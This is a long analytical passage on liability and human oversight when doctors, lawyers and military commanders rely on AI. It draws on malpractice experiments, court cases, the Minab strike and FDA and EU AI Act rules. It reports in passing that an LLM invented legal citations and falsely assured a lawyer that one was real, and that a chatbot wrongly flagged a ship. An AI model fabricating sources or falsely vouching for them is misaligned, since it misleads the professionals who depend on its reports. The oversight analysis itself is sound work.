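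### Treatment advice and the standard of care

AI may recommend a treatment that most doctors would not give. Some legal scholars have argued that malpractice law discourages doctors from following such advice, because courts favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) with 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who stood in for the experts whom German courts appoint.

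Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. A higher score favors the doctor.

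| Dose the doctor gave | AI's recommendation | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

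US adults rated the decision to give either dose about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. German physicians showed this effect clearly only for the nonstandard dose, where the difference was 0.76 points. If court-appointed experts think as these physicians did, replacing the jury with an expert would not remove the pressure on doctors to agree with AI.

In all three groups, doctors who rejected advice to give standard care had the lowest average rating. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, doctors received similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected the advice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage the use of AI, and that doctors have a strong incentive to follow its advice to give standard care.

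Richard Anderson, who runs the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, is more cautious. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), he argues that doctors can put themselves in legal jeopardy by following AI advice that departs from the current standard of care. The experiment slightly supports him, since US adults rated doctors who accepted nonstandard advice 0.29 points lower than those who accepted standard advice. But the average rating was above the midpoint in every condition, so the typical participant thought the doctor's decision reasonable whatever the AI had advised. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about who would lose a case than about which choices look worse.

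The standard can also change. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that courts in both countries once tied reasonable care closely to what doctors customarily did, and now ask more flexibly what a competent doctor would do with the knowledge and resources available. Under either approach, wider use of AI could oblige doctors to use it. If most radiologists run a bleed detector on every emergency head CT, an expert witness can testify that a competent radiologist would have done so. If good trials show that the detector prevents deaths, a court taking the flexible approach might expect radiologists to use it even before most of them do.

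The investor Reid Hoffman has suggested that failing to ask AI for a second opinion could one day be malpractice. The American Bazaar's *The malpractice question with AI is not what the doctor did* objects that new technology normally becomes standard only after it is proven to improve care and then widely adopted, whereas doctors are starting to be expected to use AI before there is evidence that it helps. This is a fair objection to making every chatbot compulsory, but it is weaker for breast screening, where the large Swedish trial found that AI improved detection. Doctors' general use of AI does not make it the standard for diagnosis either, because much of that use is for paperwork or looking up research.

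Custom could also lower the standard for checking. If most radiologists start only glancing at scans the AI has cleared, a radiologist who misses a bleed after a glance has followed custom. A court that looks only to custom would excuse the mistake, but one that asks what a competent radiologist should do might not, especially if a second look takes two minutes.

### How far a mock jury resembles a real one

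Researchers use invented cases partly because real ones are hard to study. According to Penn State, most malpractice cases settle out of court and stay off the public record, and those that go to trial take years. An experiment can also keep everything the same except the AI, which no set of real trials could do.

But the participants in the Nature Health study read a short story online rather than sitting through a trial. They were told that the law requires radiologists to use the care, skill and knowledge ordinarily used by radiologists in the circumstances, but they did not hear experts argue about what that meant for this scan. In a trial, the defence could call a radiologist to testify that the bleed was faint, and the plaintiff could call another to testify that it was obvious. The jury might also see the scan, with someone pointing at the bleed. Any of this could influence jurors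 more than what the AI found.

A competent defence lawyer would also try to tell the jury how often the AI is wrong. The NEJM AI results without error rates therefore probably overstate the penalty when good figures exist. If the hospital has never measured the AI's errors, the defence may have no convincing figures to present.

Deliberation could make the effect of AI smaller or larger. A juror who understands false discovery rates might reduce it by explaining them to the others. But a group decision can also turn a modest difference in opinion into a large difference in verdicts. Suppose 12 jurors are chosen at random and the plaintiff wins whenever at least seven initially favor the plaintiff. With the study's figures for the bleed, the plaintiff would win about 56% of trials without AI and 92% of trials in which the AI had flagged the bleed. These are not forecasts, because real juries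 often need more than a bare majority and testimony changes jurors' minds.

The mock-jury studies asked only whether the doctor had breached the duty of care, but a real plaintiff must also prove causation and damage. In the chemotherapy experiment, the researchers told participants that causation was not in dispute. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often doctors would lose. The differences between versions of the scenario are more trustworthy, particularly the penalty for overruling a correct AI flag, which appeared for both diseases.

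### Defensive medicine

A few lost cases can be enough to change how doctors practise. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that 71.3% of radiology claims in 30 years of US malpractice data involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in radiology cases averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025. In a survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

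Defensive medicine means ordering tests or treatment mainly to avoid being sued. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports Bernstein's concern that AI will encourage it, with doctors ordering follow-up scans and examinations that raise costs and make patients anxious. Baird describes the incentive in Penn State's account: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

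Suppose an AI flags a bleed on a scan where the radiologist sees none. If the radiologist overrules the flag and is wrong, most mock jurors will side with the patient. If the radiologist orders another scan and it shows nothing, the patient loses some time and money but is unlikely to sue. Ordering the second scan is therefore legally safer for the radiologist, even when the flag is probably false.

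This could greatly distort decisions. The 4.8% threshold assumes that the radiologist gives full weight to both a missed bleed and a needless scan. Suppose instead that the radiologist gives full weight to a missed bleed, because of guilt and the threat of a suit, but only a tenth of the full weight to a needless scan, because most of the burden falls on the patient and the insurer. The radiologist's threshold then falls to about 0.5%, and every patient whose risk is between 0.5% and 4.8% gets a scan that does more harm than good.

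Some needless tests harm patients as well as waste money. In the Nature Health scenario, a radiologist who deferred to a false AI flag would have reported a bleed that did not exist, and the treating doctor would probably have withheld t-PA from a stroke patient who needed it. That patient, too, could suffer lasting brain damage and might have grounds to sue.

The incentive is different when the AI finds nothing. Radiologists who agreed with a wrong negative were not clearly better protected than those who worked without AI, so fear of a suit still favours looking carefully. But when participants were told that only 1% of the AI's negative findings were wrong, 34% sided with the plaintiff in the bleed case, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI. A radiologist who expects that reaction has less reason to fear a suit after trusting the AI's negative finding. This could reward over-reliance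 in the cases where a tired radiologist is most likely to miss something, although a low false omission rate is also a legitimate reason to spend less time on a scan.

Pressure to agree with AI can also do some good, because doctors often reject correct advice. A radiologist who takes a second look at every flag for fear of a lawsuit will catch some bleeds that would otherwise go unreported. But jurors never see the false flags that doctors rightly overruled, so the pressure is much the same whether 27% or 82% of a program's flags are right. This pressure will improve care where doctors trust a good program too little and worsen it where they already trust a poor one too much.

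### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

Few courts have ruled on whether a doctor who used AI was negligent. Bettelheim reports that experts see few established precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields such as radiology, and Anderson says he has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI. The Alabama Supreme Court decided a similar case in 2023, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, although the software applied fixed rules and the court did not call it AI. Justia has the full opinion.

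In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, owned by two family doctors. His father had recently died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic used a screening program licensed from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into its software. The software produced a report that labelled each result normal or abnormal.

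Sampson's report listed his heart ultrasound measurements as within the normal range. It also listed his electrocardiogram as normal, but one of the clinic's doctors had read that test, not the software. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he had a clean bill of health. The doctor who reviewed the report later testified that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images before Sampson died. He collapsed and died on October 5, less than three weeks after receiving his results. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

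His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise and the clinic for fraud and negligence, and the two doctors for negligence. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. The Supreme Court upheld parts of that judgment and reversed others:

| Claim | Supreme Court's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence against the doctors and clinic | Revived | They had never asked the trial court for judgment on this claim |
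| Negligence against HeartWise | Rejected | Several, including how the licence divided the work |
| Fraud against HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that its website helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Fraud against the clinic | Rejected | No evidence that the sign and brochures in its waiting room changed his decision |

The licence stated that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise argued that it therefore had no duty to diagnose or treat Sampson, and compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and interprets. The court agreed that the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing disease and deciding whether to refer a patient to a specialist. Under the licence, HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the data correctly and send back the report.

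Bettelheim (2026) writes in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, but the court's opinion is narrower than that. The court accepted that a material mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably injure a patient, and that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and having accurate rules in the software. But Sampson's widow had not claimed that HeartWise failed at either, and she had no evidence that it did. Her negligence claims concerned medical care, which falls under a state medical liability law that both sides agreed did not apply to HeartWise. A patient who could prove that a program's rules were wrong might therefore do better, even if the licence had the same wording.

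The widow's own experts also helped HeartWise. One of them, a cardiologist, testified that the program was built for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have used it on a man of 29. He blamed the clinic and said he was not criticising HeartWise. A program's result, like its calibration, can mislead when the patient is unlike those it was designed for. If the law treats that mismatch as the doctor's mistake, doctors need to know which patients a program suits.

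The licence did not protect HeartWise from the fraud claim. In court, the company called its program a screening tool that left diagnosis to doctors, but a brochure advertised that it "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The fraud claim was based on similar material on the company's website. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false or caused the death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the trial court. One justice dissented on this claim, noting that Sampson had written on a form at the clinic that he heard about it from his sister. Still, a developer that promises patients a great deal may face a fraud claim over those promises, even if its contract leaves every decision to the doctor.

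### The learned intermediary rule

American courts have long applied a related rule, the learned intermediary rule, to prescription drugs and medical devices. A manufacturer must normally warn the people who use its product about the dangers, but under this rule it can meet that duty by adequately warning the doctor instead of the patient. The doctor knows the patient's history, can weigh the risks and decides what the patient needs to hear. If the warning was adequate and the doctor ignored it, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

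The majority in *Sampson* decided the case on other grounds and did not mention this rule, but the reasoning is similar. In both cases, a professional stands between the company and the patient and takes on the medical decision. An older article on the UK and Ireland, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, also notes that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable.

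If courts apply the rule to the head CT program, a developer that tells the hospital how often the program's flags are wrong, and for which patients, would not also have to warn each patient. But the rule should not protect a developer whose program displays "99% confidence" when it is right 90% of the time, because that is not an adequate warning. The rule concerns only warnings, so a patient could still argue that the software was defective or that the company made it carelessly.

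The rule also assumes that the doctor can use the warning to make a better decision. A doctor who learns that a drug is dangerous for people with asthma can check whether the patient has asthma. A warning that a program misses 10% of bleeds is much less useful, because the radiologist still doesn't know which scans to doubt. A developer could satisfy the rule with such a warning and leave the doctor liable for errors that the doctor had no practical way to find.

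## Lawyers and military commanders: the same problem under other conditions

Lawyers and military commanders also sign off on AI output, but under very different conditions from doctors. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two, usually has days to do it, and faces an opponent who is looking for mistakes. A commander who approves a target may have only minutes, relies on intelligence that other people gathered, and may never learn of a mistake. Comparing the three professions helps show whether people over-rely on AI because checking is hard, and when it is fair to place sole responsibility on the person who signs off.

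### How an LLM invents a case

A US case citation gives several facts in a fixed format. In "171 F.4th 920 (6th Cir. 2026)", 171 is the volume, F.4th is the series of law reports, 920 is the first page of the case, and the rest gives the court and the year. An LLM's training text contains so many citations that the model learns the format easily. But it can't work out a particular case's volume and page from the format, and many cases appear too rarely in the training text for it to memorise their citations.

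If a lawyer asks an LLM for a case that supports an argument and it fails to produce a real one, it can still make up a citation with plausible party names, court and numbers. Most tests of LLMs reward this kind of guessing. The model may have assigned a low probability to each digit, but the citation the lawyer sees looks like any other.

Specialist legal tools search a database of real cases and base their answers on what they find, which should make outright invention rarer, but they still make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Those rates include answers that cited a real case for a claim it did not support, an error that is harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist.

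Not checking citations is risky even when the error rate is low. If each citation has a 1% chance of being invented, a brief with 20 citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one fake. Looking up all 20 might take half an hour.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to suspensions

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injured knee. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and another signed the brief without checking the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers could not find several of those cases. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had replied that the case was real. On June 22, 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he held that lawyers must ensure that their filings are accurate. He also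 faulted these lawyers for standing by the fake cases after the court had questioned them.

Penalties since then have ranged from small fines to the loss of the right to practise. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules through a brief that cited AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The lack of time and his candour may have helped spare him a fine, but the lack of time did not excuse the violation.

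Judges have been much harsher with lawyers who were evasive or dishonest. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose false citations led a federal judge to end the case, a penalty that can also seriously harm the client. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, and noted that the New York lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

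On November 24, 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for being dishonest about four invented cases and for other ethical violations. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she also owed more than $647,000 in judgments for neglecting clients' cases, doing incompetent work and making false statements to courts, so her suspension is a poor guide to the penalty for honestly failing to check AI output.

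The software's mistake did not excuse the lawyer in any of these cases, which seems fair. After three years of publicity, lawyers should know that LLMs invent cases, and they can look up every citation before they sign, so they meet the knowledge and control conditions for responsibility. UNC Law Library reports that one state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

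### Have sanctions reduced the errors?

Publicity did not solve the problem, though many people expected it to. Willison (2025), a commentator on AI, suspected in 2023 that the *Mata* story would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, but two years later he called that assumption naive.

The best count of court decisions about filings with AI-invented content comes from Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put it at 1,545 by June 4, 2026. Vaquill, a legal technology company, found 2,184 on October 10, 1,492 of them in the United States.

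These totals imply fewer than two new decisions a day in 2025 and about five a day in both parts of 2026. Sanctions have not ended the problem, but the count seems to have stopped accelerating. We can't tell from the count whether lawyers have become more careful, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI's help, and errors per filing could have fallen while the total rose. Some older decisions may also be added to the database late. The database includes people who represent themselves, whom Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, left out of its analysis of which US lawyers make these mistakes.

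Hundreds of lawyers have skipped a check that is quick, well known and plainly their duty, so people can over-rely on AI even when checking is easy and they have time to do it. The lawyers probably wanted to avoid the effort, like the medical students who ignored a drug reference. Holding lawyers wholly responsible may be fair but not enough to prevent the errors.

Automatic checks could do more. Charlotin has developed a reference checker that detects invented citations, and a court could run such a program on every brief. That would catch fakes from careless and careful lawyers alike, and save judges some of the time they complain of losing to fake citations. It would be less useful for catching briefs that misdescribe real cases.

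### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in wars, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182. The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.

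President Trump said in March that he believed Iran was responsible. But The New York Times (2026) reported that month that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. The military later said the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the base, but as of June it had not officially admitted harming civilians. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon still had not released its findings by November 26. Much of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials.

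US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff assemble target lists. The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog reports that US officials confirmed AI helped analysts identify potential targets in the operation.

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the fullest account of the failure, by Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's review. US databases had listed the compound as an IRGC site for years. Walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff then fed the site into Maven with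 other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

The officials said some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or contradictory records, although it is not clear why they thought it would. If the officials are right, those staff made the same error as a radiologist who assumes a scan is clear because the AI marked nothing on it. The error is to treat the lack of a warning as evidence that the system checked and found nothing wrong.

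Three of CNN's sources gave a different explanation. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, they said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that people repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true of different staff or different software. The difference matters for blame, because someone who dismissed an alert knew there was a reason to check, while someone who wrongly believed that the software would catch old data was mistaken about the tool.

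Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". That defence is reasonable if the military never asked for software that would look for such problems. After the strike, however, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, so it could apparently have built them earlier. The features have reportedly already caught some anomalies. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm.

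The role of LLMs is even less clear. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, because it had recklessly failed to verify the target. The United States had not replied to the mission's requests for information. Some lawyers doubt the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) accepts that US forces committed war crimes in the conflict but rejects the mission's analysis, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's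 Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. The mission's finding concerns the United States as a whole, so it does not settle how much blame any individual deserves.

### What "a human makes the final decision" establishes

Others have made the same point as Amodei. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision about the Minab strike (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

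If they are right, the software did not launch the strike by itself, and somebody had the authority to refuse it. But that person may not have known how old the intelligence was or had time to find out. To judge whether anyone really scrutinized the decision, an investigator would need to know what the approver saw, how long they spent on each target, how often they rejected one and whether they could delay a strike without being punished.

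The pace in Iran left little time for scrutiny. O'Connor reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. One commander approving the first 1,000 in that day would have had less than 90 seconds for each, though in practice many people shared the work and some of it must have happened before the war. But Bloomberg's sources said staff had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that the pace reduced the time for further confirmation.

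The United States was partly responsible for this shortage of time, because it decided when to attack. Twenty-five analysts could check 1,000 targets in one 40-hour week, spending an hour on each. An hour could well have been enough to identify the school, which had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. The mistake looks more obvious in hindsight than it was, but the analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 didn't have the benefit of hindsight.

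The military had also cut the staff who might have made such checks. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a programme that called for mapping civilians and analysing risks before an attack. According to Torpey, the civilian harm team at Central Command, which ran the war, shrank from ten people to one. At an hour per target, that person would have needed about six months to review the first day's targets. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

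In the same war, an analyst used a chatbot that wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces prepared to intercept the ship but never boarded it, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which cites CNN's four anonymous sources. Boarding a single ship and risking a confrontation with China probably invites more scrutiny than striking one of a thousand sites.

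This kind of disaster can happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. But software that produces targets faster than people can check them can overwhelm many more staff.

### When sole responsibility is reasonable

The table compares one typical error from each profession.

| | Lawyer: an invented case | Radiologist: a bleed the AI missed | Commander: a site that is no longer military |
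|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | A minute or two in a legal database | A second look, which may also miss the bleed | Perhaps an hour of an analyst's time |
| Time available | Usually days | Often minutes, depending on the hospital's schedule | Minutes at the pace in Iran, more if planners check in advance |
| Does the error come to light? | Often, because the opponent and the judge can look up the case | Sometimes, and often too late | Only after the strike, and perhaps only if somebody investigates |

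It is reasonable to hold only the person who signs responsible if they knew they should make a check that could have found the error, they had time to make it, and nobody else's failure made the error much harder to avoid. A lawyer who signs a brief containing an invented citation usually meets these conditions. The case is harder if the lawyer got the brief from colleagues minutes before the deadline, because those colleagues also had the chance to check.

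If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Minab strike does not seem to meet the test, because an approver with a few minutes could not have found notes in an unconnected system. Other people maintained the database, set the pace and cut the staff, and they had more power to prevent the mistake. If CNN's sources are right, whoever dismissed the alerts deserves more blame, but so do any superiors who made speed the priority. An approver who had time to look and did not would still be to blame.

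Exposing errors matters more for preventing the next mistake than for deciding who is to blame. An opponent can expose a fake citation before the judge relies on it, and the lawyer's name goes on the public record. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. That was too late for the children, and months of secrecy have kept outsiders from learning exactly what went wrong. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse might never attract attention. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

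Doctors can be in either position. A doctor who could have caught a prescribing error by checking a drug reference is much like the lawyer, while a radiologist whose hospital has halved the time for each scan is closer to the commander. A hospital that wants to hold its radiologists solely responsible for missed bleeds should therefore give them time for a second look and tell them which of the program's negative findings are most likely to be wrong.

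## Human oversight: what the rules ask of the person who checks

Regulators in the United States and the European Union both count on a professional to check AI advice. A signature shows only that somebody accepted the advice. Oversight is effective if the person checking would stop most of the wrong advice without also rejecting much of the right advice. For that, they need:

- information about how reliable the advice is for this kind of patient, not just on average
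- the competence to reach a sound answer without the AI
- enough time to do so
- the authority to overrule the AI without fear of punishment
- a real chance of noticing the error, which must be visible to someone in their position

Meeting only some of these conditions can take a lot of time and achieve little. Suppose a hospital gives its radiologists two extra minutes for every head CT that the program doesn't flag. In the earlier example, the program didn't flag 933 of 1,000 patients, so the extra checks would take about 31 hours and could find at most two missed bleeds. If the program also showed which 50 of those scans had the least certain results, and both bleeds were among them, radiologists could find them in less than two hours.

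To judge its oversight, a hospital has to find cases that the program got wrong and count how many of them the radiologist caught. It can't rely on how often radiologists agree with the program, because one who agrees 99% of the time may be checking a good program carefully or signing without looking.

### Decision support that US law does not treat as a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including many kinds of software. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support. Developers can sell exempt software without FDA clearance or approval, so the agency does not assess its accuracy first. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

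1. Inputs: it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. Medical information: it displays, analyses or prints information such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. Recommendations: it supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, or makes recommendations about them.
4. Independent review: it is meant to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

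The head CT program is a device because it analyses a scan. An LLM that reads a typed summary and lists possible treatments could be exempt, depending mostly on whether it allows independent review.

To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients and the data the software needs. They should also explain in plain language how the software works, what data they developed it on and how it performed in clinical studies. When the software makes a recommendation, it should show what relevant information is missing, such as a test result.

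One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and published a summary of its performance, but it fails the independent-review criterion. Doctors can't tell which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the training cases resembled their own patients, or which factors most influenced its suggestions. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure can pass if it identifies the guideline behind them and shows how the patient matches the guideline's criteria for each option.

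### What changed in January 2026

The previous version of FDA's clinical decision support guidance, from 2022, treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation or supported an urgent decision, according to Mondaq's *Developers Take Note FDA Issues Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance*. King & Spalding's *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) objected that FDA had added conditions not in the statute.

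FDA issued revised guidance on clinical decision support software on January 6, 2026. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said the revision was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) by the law firm Covington. But Covington does not see a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental.

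The clearest change concerns software that recommends a single option. Such software still fails the recommendation criterion, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules (a policy known as enforcement discretion) if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria.

The change makes sense where guidelines leave only one choice, because without it a developer could escape regulation by padding the list with treatments that no doctor should pick. But deciding that only one option is appropriate is itself a clinical judgement. A program with no record of a patient's asthma may wrongly present one drug as the only sensible choice, and the doctor would see no alternative that might prompt them to reconsider. The National Law Review points out that FDA has not explained how it will decide whether a recommendation was the only appropriate one.

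Lawyers disagree about what happened to the discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions under the 2022 guidance's recommendation criterion. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that FDA removed it, which would let doctors use more software that FDA does not regulate. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reads the revised guidance as still regulating software for urgent decisions and warning about automation bias. According to the National Law Review, FDA removed most of the language on urgent decisions from the recommendation criterion, perhaps leaving one line in by mistake, and added new language to the independent-review criterion.

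As the National Law Review notes, FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to the independent-review criterion, which now defines the term. When applying the criterion, FDA considers both the level of automation and the urgency of the decision. On January 29, FDA reissued the guidance to correct leftover wording. According to a note on the last page, the agency deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to match the January 6 update.

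The move makes little difference to software for urgent decisions, because software must meet every criterion to be exempt. FDA reasons that professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. A sepsis alarm is therefore still a device, and so is a program that uses a radiologist's report on a head CT to recommend a drug for a suspected stroke.

In its 2022 guidance, FDA said that automation bias may occur when software offers a single answer rather than a list of options. FDA left this warning out when it moved the rest to the discussion under independent review. The omission fits FDA's new tolerance of single recommendations but removes a reason to be careful with them.

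### Does a chance to review lead to a review?

The exemption leaves it to doctors to catch bad recommendations, and experiments suggest they often won't. The FDA's examples of software that can be exempt include alerts about dangerous drug combinations. But many students in the prescribing experiment followed faulty alerts even though they had a drug reference available. The dermatology physicians also accepted some of CORA's wrong answers, even after reading the passages it cited.

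The independent-review criterion covers what the developer intends and discloses, not what doctors do with that information. A developer could meet it with a thorough description that hardly anyone reads. FDA advises putting the most relevant information first and says that some developers may need to test whether their design allows independent review, but it does not ask them to show that doctors catch wrong recommendations. Its list of recommended disclosures also does not specifically mention calibration, so a doctor could learn a great deal about a program without learning whether its recommendations are right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence.

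FDA's main defence is that Congress created the exemption, so the agency can interpret it but not abolish it. The law lets the health secretary withdraw the exemption from software reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, after notice and a period for comment. FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because review is least likely to work there. Regulation can also harm patients by delaying or blocking useful software, since correct alerts prevented many errors in the prescribing experiment.

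The exemption is easiest to defend for software whose reasoning a doctor can repeat, such as a program that matches a patient to a published guideline. It is harder to defend for a statistical model that ranks treatments, because a doctor can read everything about how the developers tested the model and still have no way to tell whether its recommendation for a particular patient is wrong.

### What the EU will require

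The European Union's AI Act has a separate article on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which covers "high-risk" AI systems. Their providers, usually the companies that develop them, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In particular, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
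- "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or overrule it
- stop it safely

A hospital or other organisation that uses such a system is a "deployer" under the Act. According to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26, as adopted in 2024, also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents.

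Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard against it, since neither warnings nor a 20-hour course prevented over-reliance in the earlier experiments. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also describes an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers for reducing the bias. The division matters because a provider can put a warning on the screen, but only the hospital, as the deployer, can decide how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour.

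| What the person checking needs | FDA's exemption | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Detailed disclosure about the software and its recommendation | Enough to understand its limits and interpret its output |
| Competence | Assumes a health professional with suitable training | The deployer must choose competent, trained people |
| Time | Excludes software for urgent decisions | Not mentioned in Article 14 |
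| Authority to overrule | Assumes that professionals use their own judgement | Required |
| A real chance of noticing errors | Usability testing in some cases | The system must help people detect anomalies, but no catch rate is set |

Article 14 of the Act does not require two people to confirm a diagnosis, but it is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

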